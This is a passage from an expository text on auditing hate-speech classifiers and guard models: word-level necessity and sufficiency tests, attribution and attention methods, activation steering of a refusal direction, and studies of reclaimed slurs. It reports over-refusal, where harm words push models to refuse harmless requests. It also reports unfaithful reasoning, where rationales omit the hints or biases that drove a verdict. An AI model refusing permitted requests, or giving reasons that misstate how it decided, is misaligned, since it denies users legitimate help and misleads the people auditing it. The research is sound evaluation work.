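To estimate the two numbers, Balkır and colleagues blanked out random sets of words and had a small language model fill each gap with one to seven new words. The blanks always included the word under test when they were estimating necessity, and never when they were estimating sufficiency. They made about 100 variants for each word, and if a variant changed several words, they divided the effect among them. They trained the gap-filling model only on text that annotators had labelled neutral. Otherwise it might have completed a phrase about Muslims with something hateful, and the classifier would have been right to flag the result.

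Here are the scores for two words in two versions of the sentence, from a BERT classifier trained to detect hate speech on Twitter:

| Sentence | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| These women disgust me so much. | women | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| | disgust | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| These Muslims disgust me so much. | Muslims | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | disgust | 0.20 | 0.33 |

The classifier flags the first sentence only when it contains both the group and the disgust, which is roughly how a hate speech policy works. In the second, "Muslims" is enough to keep the verdict with almost any other words, so replacing "disgust" rarely changes it. The classifier correctly flags both sentences, so an accuracy test on them would show no errors.

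Balkır and colleagues predicted that a classifier with this fault would also flag harmless sentences. They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, with labels for either hate speech or abuse more broadly. Sap and colleagues had examined two of these datasets, both collections of tweets, for dialect bias. Balkır and colleagues measured sufficiency on hateful sentences from HateCheck, then counted false positives on its neutral and positive sentences, such as "I love [identity]".

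| Training data and labels | Sufficiency of "women" | False positives, women | Sufficiency of "Muslims" | False positives, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger tweet collection, hate | 0.29 | 2% | 0.81 | 78% |
| Larger tweet collection, abuse | 0.34 | 2% | 0.82 | 78% |
| Smaller tweet collection, hate | 0.21 | 2% | 0.74 | 78% |
| Smaller tweet collection, abuse | 0.43 | 31% | 0.41 | 22% |
| Reddit posts, hate | 0.71 | 36% | 0.88 | 82% |
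| Reddit posts, abuse | 0.64 | 42% | 0.88 | 96% |

The results fit the prediction well. Five classifiers had a sufficiency of 0.74 or more for "Muslims", and each flagged at least 78 percent of the harmless sentences about Muslims. The sixth had a sufficiency of 0.41 and flagged 22 percent. Twelve pairs of numbers from two groups and short template sentences are limited evidence, but the differences are large.

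Low necessity indicated a different fault. The classifier trained on the abuse labels of the larger tweet collection had the lowest necessity for both identity terms, 0.54 for "women" and 0.65 for "Muslims". Its verdicts depended on hostile wording and very little on the target. It flagged 72 percent of insults aimed at individuals, which is reasonable for an abuse detector, but also 37 percent of hostile sentences about objects, a category that includes "I really can't stand cauliflower."

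These classifiers are much simpler than current LLMs, but the method requires only verdicts, so an auditor could apply it to any LLM classifier. This would take at least a hundred requests per post.

### Attribution scores

Most tools for explaining a classifier give each word a single attribution score. The widely used LIME deletes random sets of words from the post, records the classifier's scores and fits a linear equation to them. The result resembles the bag-of-words classifier described earlier, except that its weights apply only to this post. SHAP uses a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the post's words one at a time and averages how much each word changes the score across all possible orders of adding them (in practice, across a sample of orders).

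Gradient methods require access to the model's weights. They calculate how quickly the score would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. This takes much less computation than testing thousands of edits, but a slight change to those numbers doesn't correspond to any real edit of the post.

A single score per word can't show whether the word was necessary or sufficient for the verdict. One classifier might flag a post only if it contains both "Muslims" and "disgust", while another flags any post containing either word. SHAP scores each word by its average effect on the verdict across every order in which the words could be added. In a post with both words, the later word triggers the first classifier and the earlier word triggers the second. Each word comes first in half the orders, so SHAP gives each word ½ for both classifiers, even though only the second would flag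 a friendly post about Muslims.

In Balkır and colleagues' experiment, abuse classifiers trained on two different tweet collections had similar average SHAP scores for "Muslims", 0.39 and 0.37, yet one flagged 78 percent of the harmless sentences about Muslims and the other flagged 22 percent. LIME did worse, giving "Muslims" an average score of −0.002 in another classifier with a 78 percent false-positive rate. However, all twelve of LIME's averages were between −0.04 and 0.09, so its default settings may have been a poor fit for these classifiers.

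Attribution scores are more useful for choosing which posts to test. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) compared 16 variants of attribution methods on hate speech classifiers, including the LLM Qwen3-4B. For each comment, they measured how much swapping the identity term changed the probability of the model's verdict, then checked whether the term's attribution score predicted that change.

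Occlusion worked best for BERT. For Qwen3-4B, the best methods were gradient scores that measure only the size of a word's effect. Variants designed to also show whether the word pushed the verdict towards "hateful" or "acceptable" were much worse. Wang and colleagues ranked 4,000 of Qwen's verdicts on race-related comments by one gradient score. Swapping the identity term moved the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half of the ranking and 0.09 in the bottom half.

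The same scores were a poor guide to which of several models was fairest. No attribution method consistently did as well as running the swaps on a sample of comments and comparing the results. Editing the posts is therefore the better method where it is practical, and attribution can help decide where to start.

### Attention weights

An LLM moves information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. At each step, an attention head draws on other tokens in proportions, called attention weights, that add up to one. Plotting these weights over a post shows which words the head drew information from, but not how that information affected the verdict. Later layers may ignore it or use it as evidence for leaving the post up.

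Developers can also train a model's attention to highlight the words people would pick. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) used HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators marked the words that justified their labels. They trained BERT to label posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, and penalised it when the attention weights of one chosen head departed from the annotators' marks. On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, the trained attention scored 0.539, against 0.222 for the best earlier method.

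That is a large gain in agreement with people, but it doesn't mean the verdicts depended more on the highlighted words. One way to check is to delete those words and see how far the model's confidence falls. The fall was 0.417 for the trained model and 0.447 for plain BERT, so the more human-looking highlights had, if anything, slightly less influence. (With only the highlighted words left in, the trained model kept its confidence a little better than plain BERT did.)

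The effect on fairness was mixed. The trained model missed fewer toxic posts about identity groups, but it was worse at separating toxic from normal posts when both mentioned a group, with an AUC of 0.714 compared with 0.762. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

In one example, annotators had labelled as hate speech a post that compares letting refugees into a country to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. After training, the model's attention moved to the words of the comparison, as intended. The probability of "hate speech" rose from 7 to 39 percent, but the model still chose "offensive". A moderator who saw only which words got the most attention would think the model had understood the post.

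Wang and colleagues trained some classifiers to give identity terms less attention, hoping to reduce bias. Attention scores then became much worse at identifying the verdicts that still changed when identity terms were swapped, but occlusion and most of the gradient scores that had worked well before remained useful. A model trained this way could therefore keep some of its original bias even though its attention maps show little sign of it.

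### Changing the model's internal state

The best evidence about how a model produces its output comes from changing its internal numbers and observing the effect. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) did this in *Which Words a Model Fears* to study why a single word can make a chatbot refuse a request. They measured refusals rather than hate speech labels.

One test added an unrelated harm word, such as "bomb", to the end of each of 130 prompts that eight open-weight models had all answered at least some of the time. The refusal rate rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. The prompts came from a collection labelled harmful, so a refusal was not necessarily a mistake, but the extra word did not change the request.

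A second test on one of the models, Qwen3.5-4B, used harmless prompts that it almost never refused. Adding words with especially strong effects, mostly sexual terms and slurs, raised the refusal rate by 37 percentage points compared with adding neutral words. In nearly all of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It may therefore have misread an odd prompt, which is a less serious error than reacting to a word it had identified as irrelevant.

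To find out what the words did inside Qwen3.5-4B, Zhang and colleagues combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words. Each pair had a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "illegal" and "compass". For all 2,304 combinations they recorded the model's internal state just before it began its answer, once with the harm word and once with the neutral one, and subtracted the second from the first. The subtraction removes whatever the prompt contributes to both states, along with the effect of having any stray word at the end. They then split each difference, *D*, into four parts:

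$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here *μ* is the average difference over all combinations, *A* is the part specific to prompt *p*, *B* is the part specific to word pair *w*, and *I* is the remainder. *μ* accounted for 30 percent of the total (measured by squared length) and *B* for only 15 percent. If each harm word had its own separate effect, *μ* would be small because the effects would largely cancel out in the average. The average difference for each word pointed in nearly the same direction as *μ* for 21 of the 24 words, all except "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade".

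A shared direction could still be a by-product of refusal rather than a cause. To test this, Zhang and colleagues found the corresponding direction in each of the eight models and added it to the internal state, without putting a harm word in the prompt. Adding it at one and a half times its natural size raised refusals by 4 to 39 points, while random directions of equal size changed them by at most 2 points. Attribution scores and attention maps cannot provide this kind of causal evidence.

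The team also traced which parts of Qwen3.5-4B contributed to the shift. Feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, produced 73 percent of the shift, nearly all in the later part of the network. Attention heads reading directly from the harm word contributed 1 percent. Harm words received no more attention than their neutral partners, so an attention map would have shown nothing unusual.

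The 1 percent figure covers only standard attention, which 8 of this model's 32 layers use. The other layers move information between tokens by a different mechanism, which contributed 24 percent of the shift. A feed-forward layer can't access other tokens, so information about the harm word must first have reached the end of the prompt through one of these two mechanisms. Most likely, the earlier steps carry the information there and the late feed-forward layers use it to shift the model towards refusal. Nobody has checked whether the proportions are similar in other models.

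These results may apply to hate speech verdicts, since a prompted LLM classifier computes its "Yes" and "No" logits from the same place, the internal state just before the answer. If many slurs push that state in one shared direction, they could act like the slur in the earlier example, which adds 2 to the gap between the logits in any sentence. But a moderation prompt signals that offensive text is likely, and fine-tuning a guard model may change the direction or remove it. Repeating the crossed design with posts instead of requests, and measuring the gap between the logits instead of refusals, would test whether the effect carries over. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether safety training creates the direction, so their results don't show where this sensitivity comes from.

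### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

Asking the model for its reasons is much easier. Some LLM classifiers generate a rationale after the verdict, so the rationale can't have caused the verdict. Others first generate step-by-step reasoning, known as a chain of thought. That reasoning can influence the verdict, but the model can also base the verdict directly on the post and generate reasoning that merely fits it.

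An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its output. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that reasoning can be persuasive without being faithful, and can hide biases learned in training. The standard test adds a misleading hint to a question. If the answer changes to match the hint but the reasoning never mentions the hint, it has left out a cause. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the answer changes while the reasoning stays almost the same.

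*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues found that models often justified stereotyped answers without naming the feature that had influenced them. Newer models trained to reason at length do better, but they still mention the hints they rely on less than 20 percent of the time, according to the review of experiments in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Similarly, a slur in a post could change a moderation model's verdict without appearing in its rationale, which might cite a hostile tone instead.

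*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that reasoning is more likely to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. Models may not need it for moderation. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model twice on the same examples, once to generate reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. The two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 out of 100 on a standard measure of accuracy, so the reasoning made almost no difference.

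Na also tested whether a guard model's verdict was fixed before it generated any reasoning. Resampling the reasoning changed the verdict on only 5.08 percent of inputs. This is weak evidence that the verdict was fixed beforehand, because a model that leans towards "harmful" will usually generate reasoning for "harmful" each time, and that reasoning might still determine the verdict. Na's other test gives better evidence. A simple classifier trained to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning gave about the same confidence, 0.67, when applied near the beginning. The early state therefore already contained information about the verdict, although 0.67 is not very high and an average can hide verdicts that changed along the way. Na tested small models that judged chatbot conversations for harm in general, and larger models applying a complicated policy might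 depend more on their reasoning.

*BEAVER* (2025) provides some evidence that models' answers match their reasoning, at least in a toxicity task. Two reasoning models that had decided in their reasoning to refuse a request rarely went on to give a risky answer (5.8 and 3.0 percent of cases). In a coding task, however, 22 and 49 percent of the answers were insecure even though the code drafted in the reasoning was secure. The toxicity result may not apply to moderation, because the models were responding to requests rather than labelling posts. An answer can also match the reasoning because both have the same unstated cause.

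Some new guard models deliberately separate the verdict from the explanation. *RealGuard* (2026) describes one that reaches its verdict through internal states and produces an explanation only on demand. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a similar model and evaluates the reconstructed reasoning partly by how closely it resembles the reasoning of the guard's teacher model. An explanation can closely resemble the teacher's reasoning without describing how the guard model reached its own verdict.

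Asking an LLM which words decided its verdict doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B list the five words that best explained each of its verdicts on race-related comments. Swapping the identity term in a comment changed the probability by an average of 3.55 points when the list included that term and 1.49 points when it didn't. The lists were therefore somewhat informative, but far less so than the gradient score, which separated the verdicts into groups averaging 5.02 and 0.09 points. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, was no better at picking the words. When asked directly whether its verdicts relied on bias or stereotypes, Qwen3-4B answered yes for only 86 out of 4,000, and those 86 were less sensitive to swaps than the rest.

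Human reviewers can't reliably tell which words drove a verdict by reading the model's explanation. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), people rated explanations of hate speech verdicts, and explanations of wrong verdicts got lower marks for content but were still acceptably fluent. A model may also keep giving reasons for as long as someone asks. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) describes a Llama model that indicated its toxicity verdict needed no further reasons, then gave new ones when asked another question.

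A rationale is still useful as a hypothesis. If it cites the word "lunatics", an auditor can replace the word and see whether the verdict changes. *HateXScore*, by Hu and Lee (2026), makes this part of a routine evaluation by scoring whether the words an explanation quotes causally affect the verdict. For models that reason before giving a verdict, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests that cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it. If the verdict stays the same in all of these tests, the reasoning probably had little effect on it.

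*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) observes that existing guard models with reasoning generally come without any analysis of whether their explanations are faithful. *ConsisGuard* (2026) argues that a guard model's rationale must also apply the policy correctly. For example, a model's explanation could accurately give a slur as the reason it flagged a post, even though the policy allows the slur in that context.

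### Replacing one verdict with a checklist

Another approach is to build the system so that part of the decision needs no explanation. *xList-Hate*, by Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), asks the LLM ten narrow yes-or-no questions about a post instead of asking whether it is hate speech. The questions include whether the post targets a protected group, contains a slur, dehumanizes people, threatens harm, or quotes hateful words without endorsing them. The LLM answers each in a separate request, so one answer can't influence another. A decision tree, a flowchart learned from labelled posts, then turns the ten answers into a verdict.

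Some models refused to answer questions about hateful posts or ignored the required format. In those cases, the system compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" and chose the more likely answer. The kind of refusals that Zhang and colleagues measured can therefore directly affect hate speech classification, at least in smaller models.

Girón and colleagues compared the checklist with asking the LLM directly for a verdict. They used eight LLMs and five datasets, and always tested the tree on a different dataset from the one they trained it on. For the seven models with at least 3 billion parameters, the checklist had a higher AUC in 34 of 35 comparisons. With the checklist, the AUC of Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model rose from 0.625 to 0.802 on HateXplain and from 0.877 to 0.956 on HateCheck.

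Some of the checklist's gain over the direct prompt may come from extra help rather than from splitting up the question. The checklist's prompts included worked examples and an explanation of each question, and its tree learned from labelled posts, whereas the direct prompt had no examples and no training. Compared with models fine-tuned on labelled posts, the checklist did worse on new posts from the training dataset and had mixed results on other datasets.

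The trees relied most on the questions about dehumanization, threats, slurs, endorsement and incitement. They made little use of the question about whether the post targets a protected group, although most policies use that to separate hate speech from ordinary abuse. Girón and colleagues suggest that the question is redundant, since a post that dehumanizes people nearly always has a target. That seems right for many posts, but a threat can target a random individual rather than a protected group.

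The slur question became more important as the LLMs got larger. Importance here is how much the tree uses an answer to reproduce the annotators' labels. It doesn't measure how much a slur affects the LLM, so the result doesn't show that larger models over-weight slurs. Girón and colleagues think larger models recognise more slurs, including rare ones, which makes their answers more informative. Larger models may also apply the word "slur" more loosely, which would make the question a general test for insults.

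The published examples give some support to that second possibility. In one, a commenter calls people "lunatics" while arguing about the police and a pride parade. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model answered yes to the slur question, citing "lunatics" as an epithet. It also answered yes to the questions about endorsement, dehumanization, blame and exclusion, and the tree classified the post as hateful with 57 percent confidence. The annotators had labelled it acceptable. Girón and colleagues agree with the tree's verdict, and the post may well be hateful, but "lunatics" is not a slur against a protected group in the usual sense.

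Anyone can follow the path through the tree and confirm that those answers lead to that verdict, but the path doesn't explain why the model answered yes. The model generated a short justification before each answer, and those justifications have the same problem as any other rationale. A single word can also affect several answers, even though the requests are separate, because every request contains the whole post. If "lunatics" pushes the model towards yes on slurs, dehumanization and exclusion, its influence enters the tree as three findings that appear independent.

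The checklist moves most of the judgement into the answers, where it is easier to examine. People can argue productively about whether "lunatics" is a slur, and an auditor can check that answer against a written definition, which is much harder to do with a bare verdict of "hateful". A platform could also write the tree itself to match its policy. Girón and colleagues learned theirs from labelled posts, so it reproduces the labellers' habits. The obvious next experiment is to measure necessity and sufficiency for each of the ten answers, which would show whether a slur changes only the answer about slurs or the other nine as well.

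## When a slur counts for more than how it is used

Software can easily detect a well-known slur, but the word's presence does not establish that a post is hateful. People also repeat slurs to report abuse, argue about language or greet friends. Reclaimed slurs are therefore a good test of whether a classifier responds to the word itself or to how the writer uses it. Most of the evidence concerns the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here, the anti-gay slur).

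### What people do with a slur

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Get lost, you f\*g" uses the slur to label someone, while "He called me a f\*g" mentions it to report what someone else said. Quoting, reporting and discussing a slur all count as mentioning it, as does most counter-speech that repeats one.

A classifier that separated use from mention perfectly would still have trouble with reclaimed slurs, because a man who proudly calls himself a f\*g is using the word, as an attacker does. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) divides reclamation into two kinds, following the philosopher Robin Jeshion. In pride reclamation, the word becomes an acceptable name for the group, as "queer" has. In insular reclamation, members say it to each other to show camaraderie, but it remains unacceptable in general, as with the n-word.

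| What the writer does | Invented example | What a classifier needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | "Shut up, you f\*g" | Whether the two people are friends joking |
| Quotes | "'No f\*gs here.' Lovely note to find on our door" | Whether the writer endorses the quoted words |
| Reports | "A man called me a f\*g at the bus stop" | Usually nothing beyond the sentence |
| Discusses | "Should straight actors say f\*g on stage?" | Usually nothing, unless earlier posts show that the question is a taunt |
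| Affirms | "Happy birthday to my favourite f\*g" | Who is speaking, and to whom |

Some slurs also have unrelated meanings. The f-slur is British slang for a cigarette, and one tweet in Chance and colleagues' collection is about smoking 20 at once. Perspective's identity-attack score for that tweet was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who wanted it reported.

### Speaker, audience and thread

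The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts from 2025 that Meta removed and then restored after the Board asked about them. In a Greek video, a drag queen used a local equivalent of the f-word to describe their own walk and clothes, so a moderator needed to know who was talking. In Ecuador, someone greeted a friend with a word long used to demean indigenous and mestizo people but often affectionate there. In an American video, a white rapper answered a Black rapper's performance by repeating its lines with an anti-white slur in place of the n-word. The video makes little sense without the earlier performance. The Board doesn't report whether people or software removed the posts.

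A slur can even count against material that doesn't contain it. The Oversight Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* concerns a set of nine images from Brazil about older lesbian couples. Two of the images included a reclaimed slur, but Meta removed one of the other images.

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) measured how much the speaker's identity affects whether a slur is judged harmful. They took 109 tweets from users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and replaced the slur in each with various LGBTQ+ slurs. Six gender-queer annotators then judged whether the sentences would be harmful if written by a member of the targeted group, and if written by an outsider. They labelled 15.5 percent harmful for an in-group author and 82.4 percent for an outsider.

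Part of that gap comes from the annotators' instructions, under which nine of the eleven kinds of harm counted only if an outsider wrote the post. But many people treat these words in a similar way, and under any such rule, a moderator often can't determine the right verdict from the text alone.

A platform could try to infer who the author is. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict whether an author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community and combined it with a hate speech model. On Italian and Spanish posts, the combination did about as well as a strong BERT-based classifier that made no such prediction. Better predictions might help more, but Chance and colleagues oppose guessing users' identities at all because it supports surveillance.

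### Gender-queer posts and the models of 2023

Dorn and colleagues also gave their sentences to Perspective, to another toxicity classifier called Detoxify, and to three LLMs: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. They reported results as F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of harmful posts that the system catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

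When annotators labeled posts as if the author belonged to the group the slur targets, GPT-3.5 caught 97 percent of the harmful posts, but only 18 percent of the posts it flagged were harmful. Its F1 was therefore about 0.30. Telling the model that the author belonged to the group raised F1 to 0.39, and adding four worked examples with explanations raised it to 0.47. Telling LLaMA 2 about the author made no real difference, but the examples raised its F1 from about 0.3 to 0.53.

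Some sentences make the author's membership clear, for instance with "some of us". On these, no model's F1 exceeded 0.24 under any prompt, which Dorn and colleagues present as their most striking result. This is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the published recall figures imply that only 15 of these 464 sentences were harmful, and F1 tends to be low when the thing to be detected is so rare. Mistral scored the 0.24 when given worked examples. It wrongly flagged only about 5 percent of the harmless sentences but missed two-thirds of the harmful ones. GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt failed much more clearly, since the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 60 percent of the harmless sentences.

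The study's best evidence that LLMs over-weight slurs comes from swapping one slur for another in the same sentence. The choice of slur explained at most 5 percent of the variation in the annotators' judgements, but at least 19 percent of the variation in each LLM's scores under the basic prompt. The slur's influence on the LLMs' scores shrank as the prompt supplied more context.

### 300 posts and nine systems

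*Policy Over Purpose* covers systems that platforms might adopt as Perspective shuts down. Chance and Chang tested four general models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a small model called WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective as a baseline.

The researchers used the 300 posts in the IYKYK dataset, 100 for each of the three slurs. Of these, 146 came from Twitter and 141 from DynaHate, a synthetic collection designed to fool hate speech classifiers, so the error rates can't be read as rates for ordinary posts. Twenty-one members of the targeted communities annotated the posts, with six to nine people for each slur.

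For one question, annotators had to suppose that the author was in-group and say whether the slur showed pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither. Chance and Chang merged the two kinds of reclamation, treated "neither" as derogatory and took the majority vote. This method classed about 59 percent of the posts as reclaimed.

Accuracy can be misleading here, because a system that called every post reclaimed would be right 59 percent of the time. Chance and Chang therefore also used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond chance. Here is an invented result for 100 posts:

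| | Annotators: reclaimed | Annotators: derogatory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: reclaimed | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Model: derogatory | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The model and the annotators agree on 30 + 25 = 55 posts, so the observed agreement is 0.55. If the model had assigned its 45 "reclaimed" and 55 "derogatory" labels at random, the expected agreement would be 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.49. Kappa is the agreement gained over chance, divided by the most that anyone could gain:

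$$\kappa = \frac{0.55 - 0.49}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.12$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. A system that gives every post the same label always gets 0, however accurate it is.

Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs and was highest for the b-word. For the n-word, every system scored at or below chance except Llama 3.1, which reached only 0.04.

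Systems built for moderation did not consistently do better than general-purpose models. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it is based on, but WildGuard did worse than WildChat, and Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 were practically tied. Llama Guard 3 put nearly all the posts it flagged in its hate category, whether annotators considered them reclaimed or derogatory.

WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, so the few posts it passed must have been ones that the annotators considered derogatory. Its accuracy was 37 percent, lower than the about 41 percent it would have achieved by flagging everything.

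### Adding definitions to the prompt

Chance and Chang then tested what they call steering. In the basic prompt, they asked the general models whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, without defining either term. In the steered prompt, they added definitions of both terms and of eight contexts, such as quotation, counter-speech and discussion of the slur.

F1, now calculated with "reclaimed" as the positive class, rose for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat. When steering changed a label, the new label was usually right for Gemma 2 but usually wrong for Llama 3.1 and WildChat.

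The rationales changed more consistently than the verdicts did. They mentioned things like emoji, hashtags and power dynamics with the basic prompt, but repeated words from the definitions with the steered prompt, including "identity", "camaraderie" and "low opinion". The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the steered prompt, became the most distinctive term in the models' explanations of why uses of the n-word were derogatory. Many of the models had mainly learned to repeat the definitions, though a platform reading these rationales might think they had learned to apply them.

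The models were also poor at identifying context, which they need to separate use from mention. GPT-4o chose the same context as the annotators for 35 percent of posts with the basic prompt and 40 percent with the steered one. Gemma 2 improved from 25 to 41 percent, but WildChat fell from 28 to 5 percent because it put everything into three categories. The annotators found this task hard too, and their agreement on context was low for all three slurs.

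ShieldGemma takes a written policy, so Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the model didn't get much better at telling reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. Its average probability of a violation fell for both, by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Many reclaimed posts had originally scored too high, so lowering the scores for both kinds of post corrected some mistakes.

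Chance and Chang call the drop uniform, which is slightly too strong because one average fell twice as far as the other. But the difference varied by slur. For the n-word the drops were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the b-word the scores of derogatory posts fell further. A platform that adopted this policy wording could therefore restore some reclaimed posts but miss more attacks.

The F1 of 0.64 is also low by itself. If 59 percent of posts are reclaimed, a system that labels every post reclaimed has a higher F1 of 0.74, from a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1.

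### Did the models and the annotators answer the same question?

The annotators assumed that the author was in-group. According to the prompts in the study's appendix, the general models were told to assume this only in the steered condition. The basic prompt didn't mention the author, and neither did the inputs to Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Perspective. The study therefore scored most of the systems against labels based on an assumption they hadn't been given.

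IYKYK also had annotators judge whether the slur was derogatory, with instructions to assume nothing about the author. They answered yes 58.5 percent of the time, so the posts that looked mostly reclaimed under the earlier question look mostly derogatory under this one. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one counts posts by majority vote and this one counts individual answers.) A model that called an ambiguous post derogatory under the basic prompt may therefore have given a reasonable answer. Scoring the model's labels against the second question would show how many of the apparent errors remain, and the data to do it already exist.

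The mismatch also makes the steering test harder to interpret. The steered prompt added both definitions and information about the author, so GPT-4o's improvement could come from either. A third prompt that stated only that the author was in-group would separate the two effects.

Perspective's scores fit the idea that systems treat authors as outsiders. Chance and colleagues compared each score with the share of annotators who would report the post. For the n-word, the average gap was 0.14 when annotators assumed the author was an outsider and 0.42 when they assumed the author was in the group. Across all three slurs, the gaps were 0.22 and 0.30 respectively, though for the b-word the gap was slightly smaller when annotators assumed an in-group author. The comparison is rough because a Perspective score isn't meant to predict what share of a particular community would report a post.

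The tweet about cigarettes is neither reclaimed nor derogatory, and the same is true of a neutral discussion of a slur or a quotation that the writer condemns. Because this scheme treats "neither" as derogatory, a model gets no credit for recognising that such posts are harmless.

"Unsafe" also doesn't always mean "derogatory". A post can contain a reclaimed slur and still be unsafe because it is sexual or threatening. Treating the two labels as equivalent seems fair for Llama Guard 3, which nearly always gave hate as the reason. WildGuard gives no reason, and its makers designed it to judge users' requests to a chatbot, which these posts are not. It flagged every reclaimed slur, which is a good reason not to use it on social media but little evidence of how well it does its intended job.

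The labels and rationales attributed to Omni-Moderation probably came from a different model. According to OpenAI's documentation, the moderation model returns only flags and scores, and developers who also want text get it from a general model in the same request. The harm scores are still informative, since they were often high for reclaimed posts and near zero for derogatory uses of the b-word. A low hate score can be correct for an insult to one woman, which OpenAI would class as harassment, but many of the derogatory posts had low harassment scores too.

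Disagreement among the annotators limits what any system could achieve. Chance and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two people. On whether a slur was reclaimed at all, alpha was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.10 for the f-word and −0.03 for the n-word. The annotators agreed no better than chance on the n-word, so a system would struggle to match their majority vote except by luck. The systems also did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word. Unreliable labels would produce this ranking, but it may also be that moderation systems are least able to recognise Black users' language, as Chance and Chang suggest and the Perspective results support.

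Most of the models are also old. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 date from 2024, and current models might read these posts much better. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) dates Omni-Moderation to September 2024, but the model's age doesn't excuse its results, because OpenAI still offers it to developers alongside GPT-6.2.

### A filter in use on Twitch

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) audited AutoMod, a tool that moderates viewers' live chat on the streaming platform Twitch. AutoMod uses machine learning to hold back unwanted messages, and each streamer can set how strict it is. Twitch doesn't say what kind of model it uses, so AutoMod is a comparison for LLM classifiers rather than an example of one.

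The researchers set up streams that no outsider could see. One bot posted messages, another recorded which of them appeared in the chat, and a third collected AutoMod's notices about blocked messages. The researchers sent more than 107,000 comments from four hate speech datasets, with AutoMod's filters for discrimination and slurs at their strictest setting.

AutoMod caught only 22 percent of the hateful messages and blocked 16 percent of the acceptable ones. On two datasets of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation, it caught 6 and 7 percent. The researchers used an LLM to check the hateful messages that AutoMod missed, and it detected no profanity in about 90 percent of them. LLMs prompted with Twitch's guidelines did better than AutoMod.

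To test the effect of slurs directly, Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The messages were hateful both before and after the change, so AutoMod was right to block them but should have blocked the original versions too.

Another test checked how Twitch's AutoMod handles acceptable messages. Twitch's guidelines allow some sensitive words when they are clearly meant to be empowering or affectionate. Shukla and colleagues selected 20 sensitive phrases and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5 percent of the sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5 percent at the strictest. This shows that AutoMod can block sensitive wording even when the context is harmless. It doesn't show how AutoMod treats reclaimed slurs,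 because the phrases were not slurs.

AutoMod also seemed to ignore the rest of the chat. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the researchers sent them alone or mixed them with 100 harmless ones. This is a weak test, though, because unrelated harmless messages give even a moderator who reads the whole thread no reason to change a verdict. A better test would send the same reply after a friendly exchange and after a hostile one.

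Some messages, most of them containing particular slurs, disappeared before they reached AutoMod. Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch has a separate list of banned words. If so, improving the model wouldn't help a user whose reclaimed slur is on the list.

### Should a platform flag every slur?

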